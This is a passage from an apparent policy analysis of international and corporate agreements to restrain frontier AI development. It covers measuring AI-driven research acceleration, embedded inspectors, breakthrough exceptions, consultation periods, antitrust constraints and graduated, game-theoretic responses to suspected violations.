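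Both numbers are uncertain. The main evidence is that an index combining scores from many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The team wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The 80% is a subjective judgement, and there are at least two competing explanations.

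One is research compute. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With no extra compute, doubling the rate of progress would require 3.5 times as much research labour, from people or AI. If compute for experiments also doubled, twice as much labour would be enough. Tadepalli estimates that counting the growth in research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half, although a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips.

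The other explanation is a single jump in the pace of improvement. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in reasoning. Hardly anyone attributed that speedup to AI assistants. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, so the company may have gained the same benefit later. If so, the pace should settle at its new level, whereas self-improving AI could keep raising it. Another year of data would help distinguish the two explanations, but a participant facing a breakthrough report may have to decide sooner.

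Employees' estimates of their own speed-up are a poor guide to their company's overall progress. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey offered little evidence of overall risk because of its small sample and its wording, and that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". Still, a 12-fold speed-up for staff could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that such a doubling would require finding better algorithms two to three times faster. If experiments and labour matter about equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times, and by more as easy ideas run out. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this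 assessment, settles on a very uncertain estimate of tenfold. An engineer may therefore be right that her team works ten times faster even if her company's overall progress has sped up far less.

These uncertainties would make a speed limit hard to enforce. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company crosses when progress runs at twice its earlier pace and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI wasn't yet doubling the speed of its research, but in the private version of the same report it put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said they might have crossed the company's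 early-warning threshold. If a treaty imposed penalties at a factor of two, a participant measured at 1.9 and its accuser could argue in good faith for months about whether the limit had been crossed. A measured acceleration is a good reason to open talks about the limit, but it is too imprecise to justify punishment.

### Inspectors who stay

Amodei would give the embedded evaluators in his plan ongoing access like an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will take evaluators from several organisations to monitor how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee its agents,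 and how the company divides its compute.

Such evaluators would be valuable when a rumour arrives because they would already know the company's normal activity. Someone who had been there for six months would know that the company runs a large job on its cluster every quarter, while a new inspector would have to ask what the job was. But these evaluators are there at the company's invitation, which weakens their position. In METR's assessment, Anthropic could decline requests for data and redact whatever wasn't public. A restraint agreement would have to require companies to provide access and prevent them from withdrawing it during a dispute.

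*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes sending American and Chinese inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to messages, code and records of chip use, and could question staff and walk through the data centres. AI companies already log most of this for their own purposes, so the inspectors wouldn't need new technology. They could enforce fairly detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research unsupervised. To find projects outside the inspected companies, auditors would compare chipmakers' sales records with the declared chips, then check satellite images and electricity use.

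MIRI's proposed treaty (Scher et al.) combines several of these methods. Intelligence and police agencies would locate existing chips using mandatory reports, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could distinguish training from ordinary use. A technical body would coordinate the work, but the United States and China would also keep their own means of checking each other. This duplication is sensible because neither country would rely for its security on a body it didn't control.

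Permanent inspection of declared sites doesn't cover hidden ones, and finding those requires different people. Choussat and Khoja argue persuasively that an inspected company would struggle to hide a large training run from someone reading its logs. Their argument that nobody could run a large project elsewhere depends on the chip count, which is still missing a substantial number of chips.

### When openness endangers security

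The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that rival governments often fail to limit weapons, even when limits would benefit both, because monitoring can make them less secure. A government that opens its sites to show it isn't cheating may also show a rival what weapons it has, where it keeps them and how to destroy them. If inspectors need to see more than a government can safely reveal, the two sides can't reach an agreement, even if both sincerely want one. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq after 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

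AI seems a hard case for inspections because inspectors could learn how to sabotage a data centre or build a better model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. Both organisations are American, and Anthropic had invited the nonprofit in. It is hard to imagine Anthropic giving Chinese inspectors the unredacted evidence.

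Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are already leaking. Employees change jobs and publish papers, and spies can bribe insiders or break into networks, so the methods of a country that raced ahead would soon reach its rival anyway. They are probably right that no AI company could keep out a determined government forever. But stolen information arrives late and in fragments, with some risk of a trap. An inspector with access to every log would see the whole method in order. In Gan's model, anything that helps a follower learn from the leader shortens the response window. Inspection could therefore make cheating both easier to detect and more rewarding.

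How much an inspection threatens secrecy depends on the claim being checked. Inspectors who count chips or limit the connections between them learn little about how a company trains its models. Testing the models reveals more, though secure hardware could let inspectors see only the results. Only judging whether research is accelerating seems to require full knowledge of the company's work, including which ideas worked and what it plans to try next. Participants who care most about secrecy would do better to agree on compute limits and accept that these won't cover some breakthroughs.

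Managed access could narrow the conflict further, but the chemical treaty's version needs rewriting because it lets the inspected party log off its computers, which hold nearly all the evidence in an AI company. An AI version might let inspectors see how many chips a job used and for how long, while hiding the code unless those figures were inconsistent.

Some exposure may be useful, since Plan A's threat to destroy a cheater's data centres depends on it. But both sides would have to be about equally exposed, because Coe and Vaynman's objection applies fully if one side could destroy the other's centres and keep its own.

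### Who could be neutral between Washington and Beijing?

A neutral technical body is an expert organisation, controlled by no single participant, that tests claims and reports its findings. METR has the expertise but would struggle to convince Beijing that it is neutral. It lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to their models. It also works with American, British and European public bodies, but names no Chinese partner. A Chinese institute with equivalent ties would have the same trouble convincing Washington.

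The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspectors of many nationalities and decades of practice, but they are experts in nuclear material. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it summarises research and has no power to enter a data centre. A new agency would have to hire people who understand frontier training. Most of them work for the companies it would inspect, and many own shares in those companies. The agency could pay its staff well and require them to sell those shares, but it would take years to build.

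Argentina and Brazil avoided having to find neutral inspectors by setting up a joint nuclear agency in 1991. Each country's inspectors visit the other's sites, and the IAEA inspects both. Each country trusts the findings because its own people took part. Relations between the two had already improved by then, which made this much easier than it would be for the United States and China.

The United States and China could use the same arrangement to establish facts and have outsiders settle disputes. A mixed team would visit a site and sign a single record of what it counted and measured, even if its members wrote separate opinions about what the measurements meant. The joint commission on the Krasnoyarsk radar was useful in much the same way. A small panel from countries acceptable to both governments could decide whether an inspection request was abusive and choose the tests. Both governments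 should pay fixed shares of the panel's budget several years ahead, so that neither could cut its funding after an unwelcome finding.

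## Consultation periods and the right to invoke an exception

A breakthrough exception has to specify who decides that a breakthrough has happened and how long the other parties have before the limits lapse. Suppose a mixed team of inspectors agrees on how many chips are in company B's data centre but disagrees about what they were doing, while company A's own data centre is still half idle. If A can invoke the exception alone and act the same day, its board can end the agreement in a single meeting out of fear. But if A needs B's consent and then has to wait a year, it will probably ignore the clause and leave.

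### Who decides that a breakthrough has happened?

Arms control treaties usually let each party decide for itself whether events justify withdrawal. Under Article X of the NPT, a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and describe the events, but it doesn't need their agreement. The ABM and INF treaties used nearly the same wording but required six months' notice.

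Such a withdrawal clause makes it easier for a nervous government to sign, and only North Korea has ever used the one in the NPT. But the clause does little to stop a government that wants to leave. When North Korea revived its suspended withdrawal in 2003, it argued that only one day of its notice period remained. Finke recounts that the United States left the ABM Treaty because of possible missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states, not because of anything Russia had done. If an AI agreement used the same wording, one party could leave over a rumour, or over an advance that its rival made within the rules.

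A joint vote would prevent that, but with only two participants, each would have a veto, and B won't vote to find itself guilty. B might vote honestly if an outsider had made the advance, since it would then want the same relief as A. In a larger agreement the other members could outvote B, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let third countries hold the deciding vote.

Alternatively, A could invoke the exception, and a neutral technical body would have a fixed time to override it. If the body hadn't ruled by the deadline, the exception would take effect, because otherwise B, if guilty, could win by obstructing the inquiry. A could obstruct it too, so the time limit should be paused whenever A withholds evidence it has promised to show.

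Trade law offers a way to divide decisions between A and such a body. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may take any action they consider necessary for their essential security, but only in listed circumstances, such as a war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel upheld Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. The panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed, but left Russia to judge which measures it needed, as long as it acted in good faith. In an AI agreement, the neutral body could likewise decide whether the advance had happened, and A could decide how far to loosen its limits, up to an agreed ceiling.

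The United States lost similar cases in December 2022, when panels found no emergency that could justify its tariffs on steel and aluminium. It rejected the rulings and appealed to a body that had no judges left. An override also wouldn't stop a great power that was determined to leave. But it would deprive A of the claim that it had left under the rules, which could matter to A's allies and legislature.

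### Plan A's missing procedure

Plan A would leave such disputes to the two presidents. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement is supposed to narrow what governments bargain over, citing the WTO's dispute system as an example. Plan A describes in detail how each country could destroy the other's data centres, but hardly describes how they would settle a disagreement before that. In its scenario, a training practice is banned if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, think it unsafe, and the critic sees no reason to expect wise decisions from that. The critic thinks the plan lacks a procedure because any rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, not because the planners simply forgot to add one.

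The AI Futures Project defended the proposal by arguing that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present. The critic replied that the lack of structure would stop governments from signing at all, because leaders would be giving a rival the power to damage their economies, and the rival might use it for reasons unrelated to AI. China, for instance, might gain from destroying everyone's compute if its own economy depended on compute less than others did.

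The WTO is a weaker example than the critic suggests, because the United States defied it. But the point about signing still holds. A government may be more willing to accept a dangerous mutual threat if it knows what would happen in the weeks before anyone carried out the threat, even if it suspects its rival might ignore the procedure.

### Why using the exception should cost something

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, studied clauses that let a government temporarily suspend a trade commitment. Governments can't predict when an industry at home will demand protection, so such a clause makes them more willing to sign and less likely to quit. But using the clause has to require some sacrifice, or governments will use it whenever that is convenient.

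Suppose a participant gains 1 by loosening its limits in an ordinary quarter and 10 by loosening them in a real emergency, which occurs in one quarter out of ten. Each time one participant loosens its limits, the other loses 4.

- **The exception is free.** Both loosen every quarter. Each gains 1.9 on average and loses 4, so each ends up 2.1 worse off than if both had held.
- **The exception costs 5, paid to the other participant.** Both loosen only in emergencies. Each gains 1.0 a quarter on average and loses 0.4. The payments cancel out over time, so each ends up 0.6 better off.
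- **The exception costs more than 10.** Nobody uses it, and a participant in an emergency has to suffer or break the agreement.

The price also affects how much evidence A needs before loosening. If A puts the chance of a real emergency at p, loosening is worth 1 + 9p, which exceeds a price of 5 when p is above 44%. In the earlier example, one report raised A's estimate to 17% and two independent reports raised it to 46%, so A would wait for the second report even if nobody else reviewed A's evidence.

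This stops working if A thinks it could lose for good. If loosening in a real emergency is worth 100 instead of 10, A will pay 5 even when it thinks the chance of a real emergency is only 4%, which is below the 5% it believed before any report. A price of 45 would restore the 44% threshold, but the participants would have to agree in advance on how bad losing would be, and they probably can't. A government should also pay before its limits lapse. Unlike a trade minister, who expects to need the agreement again next year, a government that expects to win the AI race outright won't worry about a debt that falls due afterwards.

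A refundable deposit would be better for an honest participant. Suppose A puts down a deposit of 9 and loses it only if the neutral body finds the report false. A's threshold is still 44%, but A loses nothing if it was right. For companies, the deposit could be money. Money matters little to the United States or China, and a deposit of chips would weaken A just when it might need them. If A is one of these countries, it could instead let B carry out extra inspections of its sites. A would give up some secrecy, and B could see how far A had loosened its limits.

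### What the companies have promised

AI companies' own safety policies contain exceptions that let a company loosen its safeguards if a rival is reckless first.

OpenAI adopted the most detailed exception in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. If another developer builds or releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic said in its October 2024 policy that it might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would acknowledge the risk and press the American government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that whether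 it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

| Policy | What the rival must have done | Who decides | Evidence required | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | "Rigorous" confirmation, by OpenAI | A public statement, with no waiting period |
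| Anthropic, October 2024 (since revised) | Passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or come close to it | Anthropic's leadership | None specified | An acknowledgement of the risk, with no waiting period |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Failed to adopt similar measures | Google's internal councils | None specified | None |

In every case the worried company judges its own claim and can act at once. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival does restrain it, but less so if the rival then lowers its safeguards further. Anthropic's February 2026 revision tied any delay to its lead over competitors, so a rival's breakthrough could end the duty to delay without anyone invoking an exception.

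Two promises would instead make a company slow down on news about a rival. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), commits the company to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to human-level AI before OpenAI does. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This is clearer than most triggers, but OpenAI decides whether the rival is careful enough, and few companies would say that a competitor is.

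Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It added that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. None of the three companies' policies names an outside adjudicator.

### How Finke arrives at four months

Treaties differ widely in how much notice a member must give before withdrawing. Finke reviewed eight arms control and environmental agreements and their successors, and found notice periods of three months in New START, a year in the Paris climate agreement and two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Japan gave notice under the naval treaty in December 1934, so the other navies had until the end of 1936 to prepare for an unrestricted arms race.

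Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement that caps training compute. He imagines an outsider, previously far behind, that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The participants need to be free of their limits in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre takes 12 months, but somebody has already built a smaller one in about four, so Finke uses the shorter time. His figure is fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

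Four months is sensible for the case Finke describes, especially since the outsider would still have to train its model after finishing the building. The figure depends on construction not getting faster, and on participants having no reliable way to foresee or prevent an outsider's growth. It also doesn't fit a rival that already has a data centre and finds a better training method.

Finke would leave out a right to withdraw if no outsider could build frontier AI. Participants might still be able to leave, because treaty law sometimes lets a country withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, and he thinks the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking them could qualify. He would also end the agreement after five years unless the participants extended it or agreed on conditions for relaxing it. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the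 limits to lapse have a strong reason to prepare beforehand.

### What a month of talks costs

A notice period for permanent withdrawal needn't apply to a temporary response. If it did, A could have to wait while a cheater overtook it. In Gan's main example, catch-up time starts at 12 months and the agreement needs a response window of 6.89 months, so a delay of more than 5.1 months would rule out the agreement from the first day. The six months' notice in the ABM and INF treaties would be too long. With Finke's four-month period, the agreement could hold for a little less than four months.

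A consultation period can be much shorter, but if work can't restart until the talks end, one month of talks still moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and two months move it to month 10.9. The date moves this far because, around then, each further month of the pause shortens catch-up time by only about a week.

Subtracting the window that the agreement needs from Gan's catch-up times gives the longest delay that participants could afford at each date:

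| Month of the pause | Longest affordable delay | If monitoring cost half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 months | 8.6 months |
| 6 | 3.4 months | 6.8 months |
| 12 | 1.7 months | 5.2 months |
| 18 | 6 days | 3.7 months |
| 24 | None | 2.3 months |

The delay covers every step from the finding to the restart, so talks can take up only part of it. Participants who want a month of talks at the beginning should therefore write a shorter period for later years into the agreement, or spend the first year making monitoring cheaper.

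These figures understate the value of talks because Gan's model has no false alarms. Real participants will sometimes be wrong about a rival's breakthrough, and a few weeks of talks could save the agreement if someone uses the time to visit the site or find a second source.

### Getting ready while the talks go on

A can recover some of the lost time by preparing during the talks. Suppose the talks take a month and restarting the data centre takes another, because engineers have to move customers' work elsewhere, load the training data and test the connections between chips. If A restarts the data centre during the talks, it halves the delay, and the agreement can hold until month 14.8 instead of 10.9.

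But A's preparations look much like the start of a race. B may see them and prepare too, and then neither can be sure the other is still waiting for the talks to finish.

Preparations would be less alarming if the agreement explicitly allowed them. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A has already decided to leave. If the agreement doesn't mention preparations, perhaps 80% of participants who had decided to leave would prepare, but only 10% of the others would. Seeing A prepare would then raise B's estimate to 67%. If the agreement allows preparations, perhaps all of those who had decided to leave and 90% of the others would prepare, so seeing A prepare would raise B's estimate only to 22%.

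The agreement could list the permitted preparations, require A to announce them, and let B make the same ones. A might load data and test its network but not begin training, with inspectors at the site to confirm it. This is risky even when both sides are honest, because once both have prepared, either can start racing within hours. The last days of the talks would therefore be the most dangerous. If B is cheating, permission to prepare also gives it an excuse for activity that would otherwise have exposed it, so B should have to admit inspectors before it prepares anything.

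### When the participants are American companies

Two American companies that met to discuss whether to keep their limits might be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds without that weighing, including agreements to limit output, and a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output.

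A court might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. Felstead describes a Supreme Court case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be kinder to a monitored pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

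The legal risk depends on the design. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. A middle version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor and the auditor triggers the pauses, is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Felstead points out that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

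The same applies to a breakthrough exception, because a joint vote on whether the limits should lapse is a decision by competitors about their output. Letting each company decide for itself is the safest arrangement legally but the worst for the agreement. Giving an auditor a right of override avoids the vote, but the companies would have to commit to a single auditor, or each would look for the most lenient one.

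*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other companies publicly endorsed it. Public replies to an essay seem weak evidence of a pact, but if they were enough to prompt a lawsuit within a week, a signed agreement with a consultation clause would prompt one too.

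Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Critics of the companies also oppose the exemption, and Hanley and Rao (2026) reject the request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

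Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and one recalled how often industries have used safety to disguise anticompetitive standards. But many wanted official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained about this when it asked for a safe harbour for work on AI safety. The antitrust agencies have been collecting comments on new guidelines since February 2026, according to Amato.

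Clear antitrust guidance would help with ordinary contacts between developers. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often name their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason the companies don't work together more. Guidance would help less with a pause, because a favorable letter from the federal government doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

### Which domestic authority could decide?

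Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that makes developers stop at defined thresholds, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. He doesn't expect one soon. Such a law could also let a regulator, rather than the companies, decide whether the breakthrough exception applies. A's chief executive would ask the regulator for permission to loosen the limits, and the regulator could demand confidential records from B before answering. If both companies were American, this would be better than any agreement they could make themselves.

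The antitrust agencies could approve the talks but have no expertise in judging whether a model speeds up AI research. A technical agency could judge that, but it would need legal authority to suspend the limits. The government could also supervise the talks without deciding anything. During the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency sponsored an agreement under the Defense Production Act that gave makers of medical supplies a defence against antitrust claims while they coordinated under its supervision.

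For an agreement between states, the American president would probably decide alone whether to invoke an exception. President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty without a vote in Congress. Congress later required 120 days' warning before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights over members' territory, but in May 2020 the Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal without waiting. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress has the formal power to end important treaties, though the Communist Party's leaders would make the decision. A waiting period only in domestic law is therefore weak protection for the other side. Beijing would want the consultation period written into the agreement itself, with Chinese inspectors at American data centres during the talks.

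## Responses that rise in steps

Suppose the consultation period has ended, and inspectors have records showing that B trained a model slightly above the limit. A may have announced beforehand that any violation would end the agreement, a rule game theorists call grim trigger. It threatens the heaviest penalty available, which nobody would have to impose if no one ever made a mistake.

Real participants will make mistakes. If each of two participants has a 2% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated, a grim-trigger agreement has only a 23% chance (0.98^72) of surviving a 36-month pause, even if neither cheats. In the simulations of *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, an opponent's occasional errors inevitably push a grim-trigger player into permanent defection.

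The alternative is a graduated response, a pre-agreed series of countermeasures from mild and reversible to severe. Deciding how much to forgive is difficult because a response that is too mild encourages cheating, while one that is too harsh can turn a false alarm into a race.

### What one mistake does to tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly, though it looks like a sensible compromise. Each participant starts by holding to the limit, then copies what the other did in the previous round, which might last a month or a quarter. Suppose A wrongly believes that B raced last month, so A races this month. Next month B copies A and races, while A copies B's restraint and returns to the limit. They keep taking turns racing until one of them makes another mistake.

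That second mistake is equally likely to leave both holding, if the participant whose turn it is to race makes it, or both racing, if the other does. Another mistake in either state starts the alternation again. Over a long period, they therefore spend half their time alternating, a quarter with both racing and only a quarter with both holding. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, note that two such players do no better than two who choose at random.

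Making mistakes rarer doesn't change these long-run shares, because it lengthens the bad phases as much as the good ones. It does help an agreement of fixed length, which starts with both sides holding and may end before the first mistake.

### How much to forgive

Per Molander in 1985, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in 1992, worked out how often a player can forgive an apparent violation without making cheating worthwhile. Their player always answers cooperation with cooperation, and answers defection with cooperation a fixed share of the time. If T is the payoff for cheating on a partner that cooperates, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for a race and S the payoff for being cheated, that share can be at most

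q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Gan's payoffs are 3.2, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.6. They describe a single contest, so applying them to repeated rounds is only illustrative. If B cheats once, it gains 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7. If A retaliates in the next round, when B is holding again, B gets 0.6 instead of 2.5 and loses 1.9. A therefore has to retaliate at least 0.7/1.9 = 37% of the time, which limits forgiveness to 63%. The second term covers a rival that cheats in every round, which would gain by doing so if A forgave more than 1.5/2.2 = 68% of the time. The lower limit applies, so A can forgive about 63% of apparent violations.

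If both participants forgive this often and 2% of moves are mistakes, both hold to the limit in 94% of rounds. Each averages a payoff of 2.46 per round, compared with 1.83 under tit-for-tat. There is less room to forgive when mistakes are more common, as *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds in a related game where the players take turns.

Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) note in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* that random factors aren't popular in public policy, and a president seems unlikely to leave the decision to forgive China to chance. But A can deter B equally well without randomness. A response that always lowers B's payoff by 0.7 deters a single violation as well as one that lowers it by 1.9 and comes 37% of the time. This is the basic argument for mild, predictable penalties. They have to be larger if A misses some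 violations. If A notices only half, each penalty must lower B's payoff by 1.4.

Yi and his co-authors propose a fixed rule for correcting mistakes. A player that knows it has made one stops copying its opponent and does the opposite of the opponent's last move until both are cooperating again. Two players that follow this rule are cooperating again by the third round after the mistake. The rule makes the player at fault defect a second time, which would be hard to defend in diplomacy. That player then accepts retaliation without answering it, which is the useful part of the rule.

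An AI agreement could adopt that part. If A exceeds the limit because of a false alarm and later learns the truth, it would return to the limit and let B make an equal advance. The rule works best when both players can see every move correctly. Murase and Baek say it can also correct errors of perception if they are much rarer than errors of action. A false alarm is an error of perception, so A can follow the rule only after someone has established the facts.

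### Punishments that end on a fixed date

In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled firms that secretly agree to limit their output. Each firm sees only the market price, which may fall because another firm is overproducing or because customers are buying less. When the price drops below an agreed level, all the firms compete for a fixed time and then return to the limits. In the model nobody cheats, but weak demand still sets off occasional price wars. The firms have to fight these price wars because otherwise each firm could profit by cheating.

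The same approach, with Gan's payoffs, shows why good monitoring allows short punishments. Suppose false alarms occur in 5% of rounds, real cheating raises an alarm 60% of the time, and participants care about later rounds as much as the present one. One round of racing after each alarm is then enough to deter cheating, and honest participants spend about 5% of their time racing. If real cheating raises an alarm only 20% of the time, deterring it takes four rounds of racing after each alarm, and honest participants spend a sixth of their time racing.

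George Downs and David Rocke applied this kind of reasoning to arms races in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990). A government can only roughly estimate a rival's arsenal, so it has to choose how large an apparent excess to overlook. If this allowance is too small, the government will keep reacting to errors in its own intelligence, but if it is too large, the rival can safely build up to it.

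### When there may be no next round

This reasoning depends on future rounds. A can forgive B this month because it can retaliate next month, and B cares about the retaliation because it expects to face it. A decisive breakout removes both conditions. In Gan's model, a late discovery is useless because players have no way to punish a breakout that has already succeeded.

In that model, forgiveness therefore raises the number of findings A needs to deter B. At the start of the pause, deterrence takes 0.032 findings a month. If A forgave 63% of them, it would need 2.7 times as many, or 0.087 a month. Neither country would pay for more than 0.056, so the agreement couldn't begin.

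A can respond leniently to a violation that is too small to become decisive before the next inspection, such as a training run 10% over the cap, but not to a hidden data centre. The agreement should sort violations by how soon they could give the cheater a lasting advantage, as well as by how strong the evidence is.

### A ladder for AI

The table sets out one possible ladder. The triggers use the four grades of evidence described earlier, from a rumour to a confirmed violation.

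| Step | Trigger | Speed | Can A undo it? | Could B mistake it for cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A rumour | Hours, with a reply due in two days | Yes | Hardly |
| Extra monitoring | A corroborated report | Days | Mostly, but inspectors remember what they saw | Unlikely, though B may suspect spying |
| Matched preparation | A corroborated report that B hasn't cleared up by the deadline | One to four weeks | Yes, as long as no training has begun | Yes, unless A announces it and admits inspectors |
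| Limited matching advance | Documents showing how far B exceeded the limit | Weeks or months | Partly, since researchers keep what they learned | Very easily, unless inspectors can confirm where it stops |
| Sanctions on chips | A confirmed violation that B won't correct | Days to announce, months to have an effect | Yes in law, but often slowly in practice | Unlikely, though B may see an economic attack |
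| Full restart | A confirmed violation that could become decisive before milder steps work | Days if A has prepared, about a month if not | Hardly | It ends the agreement, so the question no longer arises |

A stays within the limits for the first three steps, so B has no real grievance if A takes them by mistake. The limited matching advance is the first step that breaks the original limit. If B has gained two months of progress by cheating, A may make two months of progress under inspection, and then both stop at the new level. A recovers its position, but both countries now have more dangerous models than they agreed to.

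This step can also turn into a slow race. Suppose each side overestimates the other's advance by 20% and matches its estimate. B's advance of one month looks like 1.2 months to A. A responds with an advance of that length, which looks like 1.44 months to B. The sixth reply is about three months long. If each side matches only three quarters of its estimate, each reply is 10% smaller than the last and the exchange dies out. The agreement should therefore let the injured side recover a little less than its full estimate and make up the difference with a penalty that doesn't advance AI, such as extra inspections of the cheater.

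Chip sanctions slow a cheater's growth but don't take away the chips it already has, so they do little against a breakout that is under way. They are much more effective for Washington than for Beijing, because the United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips. Two companies couldn't impose sanctions on each other, so they would have to rely on damages written into a contract.

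If the first evidence A receives is a confirmed violation, A can go straight to the step that the violation justifies. B gains nothing by giving in unless A then reverses the step, so each step should come with a condition for reversing it, such as B letting inspectors shut down the undeclared site.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, includes part of a stepped response. An accused government would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the longest time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If that didn't settle the matter, the treaty's executive council would investigate. After finding a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the use of force. Scher and colleagues hope this is quick enough for governments to wait for a ruling. In Gan's main example,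 though, a five-day explanation would use up most of the six days that participants can spare at month 18, so they would have to inspect and prepare while they waited. The council would approve challenge inspections by consensus, and if it also needed consensus to find a violation, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

### How UN sanctions returned to Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed the veto problem with a mechanism that became known as snapback. Security Council Resolution 2231, which lifted UN sanctions, let any participant in the deal report "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China couldn't protect Iran by blocking action.

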